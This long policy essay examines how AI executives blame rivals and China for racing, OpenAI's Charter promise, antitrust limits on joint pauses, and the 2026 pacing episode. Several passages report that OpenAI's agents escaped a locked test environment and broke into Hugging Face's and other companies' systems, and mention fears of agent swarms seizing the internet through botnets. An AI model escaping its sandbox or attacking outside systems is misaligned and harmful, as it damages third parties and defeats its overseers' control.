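Speakers deserve more trust when they give something up to act on what they say. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that were more than half owned by companies in China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever they operated. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The following February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars". The second phrase suggests a larger sum,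 though around $300 million would fit both. Anthropic didn't publish a calculation for either estimate.

The $300 million would be about 3% of the roughly $10 billion in revenue that Amodei gave for 2025. The real loss was probably smaller, because serving those customers would also have cost money, and Anthropic could sell some of the computing power to others. The restriction also protected Anthropic's business as well as American security, since the company had warned that such customers could use Claude to train competing models. It is still a costly signal, though a modest one. Amodei took a different kind of risk at Davos when he attacked chip sales that Nvidia wanted to make. Two months earlier, Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

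People who accuse AI companies of self-interest often have interests of their own. Just Security lists the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, among those who responded to the White House, and publishers would collect the licence fees that OpenAI hoped to avoid. Huang's criticism of export controls helps his company, which sells chips. In 2026, critics called the executives' appeals for a slower pace an attempt to control the market, and some of these critics were competitors. Since almost everyone in this debate has an interest, having one is a reason to ask for evidence but not enough to dismiss a claim, and the same standard should apply to both sides.

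Gong and colleagues' method suggests a fairer test that compares how much blame the facts justify with how much the speaker assigns. DeepSeek's success was a good reason to worry more about China, but an executive who cited it to support a request the company had been making for years was probably using it to the company's advantage.

Another test is whether the speaker accepts the premise's consequences when they burden the company as well as when they benefit it. A company that expects China to steal its technology should welcome compulsory security standards for its own laboratory. In its March submission, Anthropic asked for stronger security at AI laboratories, but a year later it declined to commit alone to a standard meant to stop states from stealing its models. OpenAI proposed security requirements for data centres abroad, but wrote that controls on model weights, "if any", should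 be balanced against the need to spread American models.

The best evidence comes when a company's interests change while the premise of its argument stays the same. Amodei has asked for limits on China's access to chips since 2023, through two administrations and after taking money from Nvidia. His interests have never clearly conflicted with this position, but he has kept to it when it was awkward. Meta told the White House in March 2025 that open models were essential to beating China, and the Action Plan that July favoured them, as Semafor reported. The next year, when Meta hoped to charge for Muse Spark, it did not release the weights, although the danger it had described from Chinese open models was at least as great as before. Zuckerberg's concern about safety might outweigh the contest with China, but Meta had told Washington that America would win that contest through openness.

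## Are the statements addressed to the rivals they blame?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta addressed their March 2025 warnings about China and global competition to the White House. Officials there could ease export rules, but they couldn't say what a Chinese lab would do if an American one slowed down. The audience matters because an executive who says "we would stop if they did" can find out whether rivals would stop only by asking them.

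### Who hears the blame

The table sorts thirty of the clearest statements that blame rivals, all from before September 2026, by their main audience. It counts each occasion once and includes company documents as well as leaders' remarks.

| Audience | Number | Occasions |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 9 | Musk at xAI's launch (2023); Altman's newspaper article (2024); Amodei's essays of October 2024, January 2025 and January 2026; Hassabis's blog post with Manyika (2025) and his essay (2026); Anthropic's scaling policy (2026); Zuckerberg's essay (2026) |
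| Journalists, interviewers and hosts | 8 | Altman to ABC News and Musk to Carlson (2023); Hassabis to Axios (2025), Abram and Stanford (2026); Kaplan to *Time* (2026); Amodei and Hassabis at Davos (2026) |
| Legislators and officials | 7 | Altman to intelligence officials (2017) and the Senate (2025); Amodei to the Senate (2023); four companies to the White House (2025) |
| Colleagues and staff | 5 | Altman to Musk (2015); Musk to OpenAI's founders (2016, 2017, 2018) and to Cursor's staff (2026) |
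| A court | 1 | Musk in Oakland (2026) |
| Investors | 0 | |
| The rival blamed | 0 | |

None of the thirty statements was addressed to the rival it blamed. Amodei and Hassabis each sat beside a competitor at Davos, but both were answering the moderator. The closest case came before OpenAI existed, when Musk, by his own account, argued about safety with Google's co-founder. Musk had no laboratory then, so he could not offer to slow down his own work.

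This is a reading of the documented cases, not a statistical sample. Another reader might split Musk's emails into a dozen cases or leave out company policies. Conversations between chief executives leave few public traces, so the zero for rivals means only that no such message has come to light. Rivals can read published essays, but executives who use them to explain why they can't slow down aren't asking rivals for anything.

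In one case in the table, the listeners could have funded OpenAI, but none of them could speak for the Chinese side. In the summer of 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. When they pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised one official he would follow up with evidence, but never did. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in *The New Yorker* in 2026, in an article that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Altman says he doesn't recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way.

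Executives also have a respectable reason to address governments rather than rivals. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a message to a rival would achieve nothing, because only someone with power over all of them can end it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that three of the leaders asked for such an authority in July 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Hassabis wanted his standards body. That month more than 1,200 employees of AI companies also petitioned Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped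 shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

If the leaders really would prefer a joint slowdown, however, they are in an assurance game, and telling each other so would help. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organised its 2023 letter, had heard leaders express that preference in private. Six months after the letter, he told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had wanted a pause but "were trapped in this race to the bottom against each other", and that "no company can pause alone".

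Suppose two of those leaders each thought the other was 50% likely to race. With the payoffs used earlier for the assurance game, racing is the better choice when that likelihood is above one third, so both would race, though both would rather stop. If each learned what the other had told Tegmark and lowered his estimate to 25%, both would hold back.

Tegmark's account is second-hand, though, and he named nobody. An executive risks little by agreeing in private with someone campaigning for a pause. By signing the letter, executives could also have told their rivals publicly that they supported a pause, without first making a deal, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

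### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had once made a promise that went much further than the letter. In its April 2018 Charter, it wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

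Most executives say they would slow down if their rivals did. OpenAI promised to give way to a careful rival even if that rival kept going. The promise contradicts a common argument for speed, that the world is worse off if anyone else leads.

But OpenAI did not say who would estimate the odds, and an outsider would need to know how far a competitor's secret work had got. The promise also applies only if the competitor is ahead. *The New Yorker* suggests that the moment for the promise had arguably come by June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". However, he was not conceding that anyone else would get there first, and without that concession the condition is not met. The promise is weakest in a close race, the kind OpenAI feared, because every laboratory can believe that it is in front.

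OpenAI did not name a recipient in its Charter either. The careful project the Charter described could be at Google, in China or at a company that did not yet exist, and OpenAI would decide whether the project's values and care were good enough. Amodei, who according to TIME wrote most of the Charter when he was OpenAI's vice president for research, now runs one of the companies with the best claim to be that project.

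No rival can invoke OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it, because OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" that both sides would have to negotiate when the time came. In 2019, when OpenAI was closing its first large deal with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this promise at the top, and Altman agreed to it. Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which made one kind of agreement harder to reach. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled to *The New Yorker*. In his telling, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and finally made another colleague confirm it. Altman doesn't remember this. OpenAI could have assisted another project without merging with it, but a merger was the most complete way to stop competing. In February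 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as a safeguard against late-stage racing.

In November 2023, after firing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, in an effort to persuade him to take Altman's place, as Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks soon collapsed over what he called "practical obstacles". Sutskever also recalled that other directors were much more supportive than he was. Helen Toner, one of those directors, denies this, as Marketing AI Institute notes. A merger would have ended the competition between the two laboratories, but the board was looking for a chief executive, and there is no sign that anyone thought the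 Charter's condition had been met.

The promise nearly disappeared when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit public benefit corporation. Its first plan, in December 2024, did not mention the Charter. In October 2025 California secured a term requiring the new corporation to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the corporation use those principles, Delaware News (2025) reported.

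Lawyers who follow the company disagree about how much this achieved, or at least describe it differently. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the litigator Tyler Whitmer, calls the Charter's promise "binding". But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Whitmer co-wrote, says the promise would be legally binding only if OpenAI put it in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which it has not done. Whitmer thinks that the attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them, and that shareholders with more than 2% might sue if the company puts profit before safety. But California's agreement is only between OpenAI and the attorney general, so a competitor that believed OpenAI should now keep its promise could do little more than write to a state official.

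OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, no longer mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Instead, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This is vaguer than the Charter, with no trigger and no promise to stop competing, but it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter and must still publish it, so it is unclear whether the older promise still holds. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to that promise and to describe what it has done to prepare.

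### Other promises, and whether they covered speed

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice. That month, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-made content. Neither the forum's founding aims nor the commitments covered the speed of AI development.

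In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came closer to addressing their rivals. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below certain limits. Keeping that promise could mean stopping a training run. But each company set its own limits and made its promise to governments, so none learned what a rival would do in return if it slowed down.

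Anthropic came closest to making an offer on pace. In a June 2026 essay about AI that designs its own successors, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that its rivals at the frontier or close behind it did the same and there were a way to verify compliance. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the passage and points out that a market leader was publicly offering to stop work on its highest-earning products.

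The offer has recipients and a condition, but nobody can check compliance because the verification system does not exist, and "we expect" is weaker than a promise. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed end and someone to adjudicate, but it proposed none of these. It did say that it would spend the following months organising conversations about coordination, and that other AI companies would be among those invited. An executive who had told Tegmark in 2023 that he wanted a pause now had a specific offer to respond to.

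### Approaches to China

Leaders of American AI companies have spoken to Chinese audiences about safety, mostly in 2023. Altman addressed a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence by video that June. He praised Chinese researchers and asked them to help with research on making advanced AI safe, but he did not ask for a slower pace.

Musk had been in Beijing a few days earlier. He said afterwards that he had discussed the dangers of AI with senior Chinese leaders and warned them that a superintelligence could replace the Communist Party in running China. The argument was shrewd because it gave them a selfish reason for caution. He had already incorporated xAI by then, but nothing in his account suggests that he offered to hold it back.

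The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that less senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023 to discuss AI's risks. Such meetings can build trust, but staff at that level could not have committed their companies to a slower pace.

In OpenAI's early years, its leaders discussed what insiders called the "countries plan", under which governments would compete to fund the company. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, told *The New Yorker* that Brockman's aim was to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma", which would make it dangerous for a country not to pay. Another participant said one idea was to sell the technology to Vladimir Putin. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, and Brockman says he was not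 serious. If they had gone ahead, they would have been creating the kind of race that they and others later gave as a reason for speed.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei suggested terms for an agreement with China, but he addressed them to the United States and other democracies. A company can't conclude a treaty, and it is reasonable for executives to leave bargaining with Beijing to their government. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his terms from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body; and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would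 sacrifice little strategic advantage. Nearly eight months earlier, he had told his Davos audience that a deal with China on pace would be very hard to enforce.

Two weeks later, on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments planned the next exchange for November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

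The hotline is for the American and Chinese governments to discuss incidents. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The announcement did not cover the pace of development. The dialogue is a better place to raise that subject, if either government wants to. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauded the hotline and the promise of further cooperation.

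### What antitrust law forbids

American executives have a legal reason to avoid a private deal with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". According to Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering the justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause, in which competing laboratories agree to stop developing and releasing products, is on the face of it an agreement to limit output.

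A safety argument might not protect the companies even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the deal. But a company would have to spend years in court to find out, and could owe triple damages if it lost.

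The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend than a pact, though still open to attack. A formal pact among the companies carries the most legal risk. The companies would need commitments, notice, verification and penalties to trust one another, and a plaintiff would use these to prove that they had an agreement.

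Amodei raised the problem in his September essay, writing that the government need not take part in talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait "for an anti-trust exemption or legislation to begin the work". Their positions were largely compatible. Amodei wanted legal cover for setting joint limits, and he too promised to start at once on what Anthropic could do alone, by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

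On 18 September, six days after the essay and the other leaders' public replies, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argued that the statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

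Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also traces the alleged plan to the employees' petition in July. The subscribers object to competitors who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company that decides on its own to slow down, or to companies that ask the government for rules or an exemption.

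In June, Felstead had already suggested ways to reduce the legal risk. He wanted a narrow safety mechanism, with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. He also noted that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors. He wrote that the legal risk would largely disappear if Congress ordered developers to stop at a certain level of danger, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

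### How much the law explains

The legal worry is genuine and predates 2026. Anthropic asked regulators in 2023 to clarify what coordination on safety the law allowed. The worry is a good explanation for why no two laboratories have signed a pact.

The law is a poorer explanation for what executives said. Tegmark blamed the race, not the lawyers, when he explained why the leaders he knew felt trapped. Amodei did not mention at Davos that it might be illegal for him and Hassabis to settle things in private, and he probably would have if the law had been the main thing stopping him.

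A public conditional offer carries some legal risk too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to tell a competitor how their price war could end. The 2026 suit also treats public statements as evidence of a deal. Cautious lawyers might therefore tell an executive not to promise publicly to do something if a named rival does the same. But Valassis was trying to raise prices, and the risk did not stop Anthropic from publishing conditional promises in February and June 2026.

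A company that slows down alone makes no agreement. OpenAI has already delayed models on its own. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Anthropic objects to pausing alone on strategic grounds, arguing that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That may be right, but a waiver would not change the strategic effect of pausing alone.

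The law therefore allows many steps that executives have seldom tried. A company could announce that it will wait three months before its next large training run, have an outside evaluator confirm the wait, and publish what it learns in the meantime. This would raise legal concerns only if the company also said how much longer it would wait if its rivals joined in.

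## What happened in 2026 when rivals said they should slow down?

For years, executives said they would slow down if their rivals did, and nobody expected that to happen. It partly happened in the second half of 2026, when leaders of competing companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and some of them held back parts of their own work.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, whereas the March 2023 letter had called for laboratories to stop at once.

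The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, all from people at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and started the laboratory Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would have to pace it.

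The obvious objection was that the companies could just stop. ABC News later wrote that the leading companies could "in theory" slow their models' progress at any time. This objection has little force against an engineer, who can't stop her employer, but more against Amodei, who can stop Anthropic.

He could argue that a company can stop its own work but can't stop its rivals' work, or even find out whether they have stopped. A joint slowdown needs a shared measure of how fast AI is advancing and a way to check what each laboratory is training, so anyone who sincerely wants to slow down only with others should want those tools first. But a company that thinks its next training run is unsafe can postpone it alone, without a government's tools, and OpenAI already had a reason to think its own was unsafe. A week before the letter, it had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment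 and broken into other companies' systems.

### Slowing down before anyone agreed

OpenAI acted first, announcing on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this later stage of training, a model tries tasks and developers reward its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework.

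In its announcement, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company wrote in *Pacing our model development* that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Altman said on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime.

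He did not make the pause conditional on what rivals did. He had a strong reason to act, since his company's agents had attacked outsiders and doing nothing would have been hard to explain to customers or the US government. Still, OpenAI had shown that a leading company could stop part of its most important work for two weeks without collapsing.

Anthropic answered that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In June the company had written that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so verifiably. Only one developer, OpenAI, had now slowed some of its work, and no outsider had checked, so Anthropic's answer was consistent with the wording of its statement. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training, amid concern about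 rogue agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It isn't known whether OpenAI's example influenced that decision.

By early September the two companies' leaders were saying similar things. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui also noted that OpenAI was short of computing power that week and had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position loses less by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

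### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, 12 September. About an hour later Musk shared it on X and added, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". Berkowitz (2026) reported this sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* and wrote that the four biggest AI laboratories had put aside years of feuds.

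The four men were not equally able to act on what they said. Hassabis had given up running Google DeepMind five weeks earlier, so his support did not commit Google to slowing its training. Musk said nothing about slowing his own models. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter. In both 2023 and 2026, he endorsed restraint when his company was behind and stood to gain if the leaders slowed down.

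Altman went beyond agreeing, explaining on X that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough to use) are expensive. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. By that standard, he can't use a common industry excuse and blame a reckless release on competition from Google or Anthropic, though the word "American" leaves him free to blame China. In an interview released the same day, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

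Meta did not join in. Zuckerberg wrote on X that every lab had the responsibility to move at a safe pace and "the ability to take its own actions to ensure that happens". He argued that companies already had good reason to be careful because they faced "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose customers would need fewer chips if the industry slowed, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a middle position, welcoming "deliberate pacing" but objecting to a handful of companies controlling it.

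In refusing, Zuckerberg denied the premise that everyone else had relied on, that no laboratory could slow down alone. He used the point to argue against coordination, but if each laboratory can slow down by itself, none can say that its rivals force it to hurry. His reply is also hard to reconcile with his essay of the month before, in which he wrote that a laboratory that did not let AI work on improving itself would inevitably fall behind.

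His argument from liability works for ordinary harms such as a data leak, where a company can compensate the customers affected. But a company that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had compensated a whole society, so the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak where the danger is greatest. Amodei later held that AI companies should stay fully liable but that regulation was also needed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

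### Amodei's three steps and their limit

Two developments had changed his mind, Amodei wrote. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

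1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access of an employee. They check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
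3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of the others. Amodei compared the evaluators to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators could tell a rival whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to slow down, which is the information developers lack in an assurance game, but they do not slow anything down by themselves. Altman called the step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reported. His response came within days and is the episode's clearest case of one company matching another's move, though the move was among the less demanding ones available.

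The second step came with a ceiling. Amodei wrote that pacing among democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian regimes, mainly China. If they slowed by more than that, projects associated with the Communist Party would pull ahead. He was treating the lead as a budget. A little arithmetic shows how far it goes, if China keeps moving at full speed and American companies would otherwise match that speed:

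| American speed compared with China's | A 6-month lead lasts | A 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 2 years | 4 years |
| Half | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay still can't exceed the length of the lead. At half speed, American companies with a six-month lead would use it up in a year. They would make six months of progress in that year, leaving them six months behind where they would otherwise have been, the same delay as if they had stopped for six months.

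Amodei hoped for more than that, "an extra year or two", but he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which would usually cover one extra year at most. For anything longer, he needs either a wider lead, which he wants export controls to provide, or China's agreement to slow down. He would need less of either if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models.

The ceiling also implies, though he did not say so, that American companies could slow down by several months without China's consent and still be level with it at the end. For years the argument had been that they could not slow down because China was close behind, but on his own figures China was not what prevented a slowdown of that size in September 2026. The remaining obstacle was the other American companies. He had told his Davos audience that he was confident of working out that problem with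 Hassabis.

### Replies from Washington and Beijing

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, spent that Saturday arguing with others in Silicon Valley that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. Late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules written for their own benefit) or an election stunt.

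If the companies slowed down at some cost, that would be evidence of sincerity, but their failure to do so would prove less than he said. A company that honestly preferred a joint slowdown, and expected to lose customers by going first, would also ask for rules and keep going. He also overlooked that OpenAI had held back some of its training the month before.

ABC News listed "pushback from President Donald Trump" among the obstacles to Amodei's plan, and wrote that the companies were competing with the blessing of an administration that did not want to lose its edge over China. If China did not stop, each month of American delay would shrink that edge. Amodei's rule already allowed for the possibility that China would never slow down. Someone who accepted the estimate of the lead could disagree with him about how much of it to give up, but could not object that he had ignored China.

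Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar moment of alarm. Global Times attributed Amodei's proposals to commercial interests. The plan looks lopsided from Beijing, because even an equal slowdown would favour the leader. If both countries moved at half speed, Chinese companies would need a year to close a gap they can now close in six months. In return, China would get protection from accidents, including American ones. That may be worth having, as the warning that November in the party journal *Qiushi* suggests, but Amodei did not present it as an offer to China.

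### Two agreements that leave out speed

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a set of voluntary commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

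The list includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had both rejected a slowdown two weeks before the signing. They could join without contradicting themselves because an auditor checks how carefully a company works, and none of these deadlines concerns its speed. The accord may still help a later agreement on speed, since auditors already inside six companies could verify compliance.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Any pact on pace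 would need all four and would ask much more of them than the Paris Call did.

Meanwhile, the companies struggled to define a slower pace. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October Altman took his employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

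### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (its tendency to do what people intend) and the security around its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment.

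*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay equals about 23% of a 6-month lead over China, about 12% of a 12-month lead over China, and nearly half of a 3-month lead over an American rival.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reached a far smaller number. In their model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities from the postponed run was 2 to 3 days, which they think is slightly too low.

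Both numbers can be right because they measure different delays. One training run starts six weeks late, while a given level of ability arrives 2 to 3 days late, because Anthropic's research did not stop in the meantime. Its staff can keep testing better methods on smaller models, and the run that begins in January will use whatever they have learned. If those improvements let the company reach a given level 39 or 40 days sooner than November's methods would have, they make up for most of the 42 days. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, only about 5 to 7% of the delay in starting the run becomes a delay in capability.

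Anthropic could still lose closer to six weeks. If the finished product reaches customers that much later, some of them may buy from OpenAI instead, even if the world's most dangerous model appears on almost the same date. The United States would have lost 12 to 23% of its lead over China only if Anthropic had been ahead of every other American company and all of them had waited too. The delay may also reduce danger without changing any date, if Anthropic can protect weights in January that thieves would have stolen in November. Nobody outside the company can tell yet how well it is using the time.

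A smaller announcement in the same essay may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Lifland's group estimates that if the rule stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 14-day wait can matter more than the one-time, six-week postponement of the January run because it applies again with every new model.

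Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on everybody, of 60 to 90 days at first. This allows an unusually direct comparison between what an executive will do alone and what he says he would accept if his rivals had to do the same:

| | Anthropic alone | If the law bound every frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model works on its successors | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Estimated delay to fully automated AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
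| Estimated delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | about 3.5 to 5 months |

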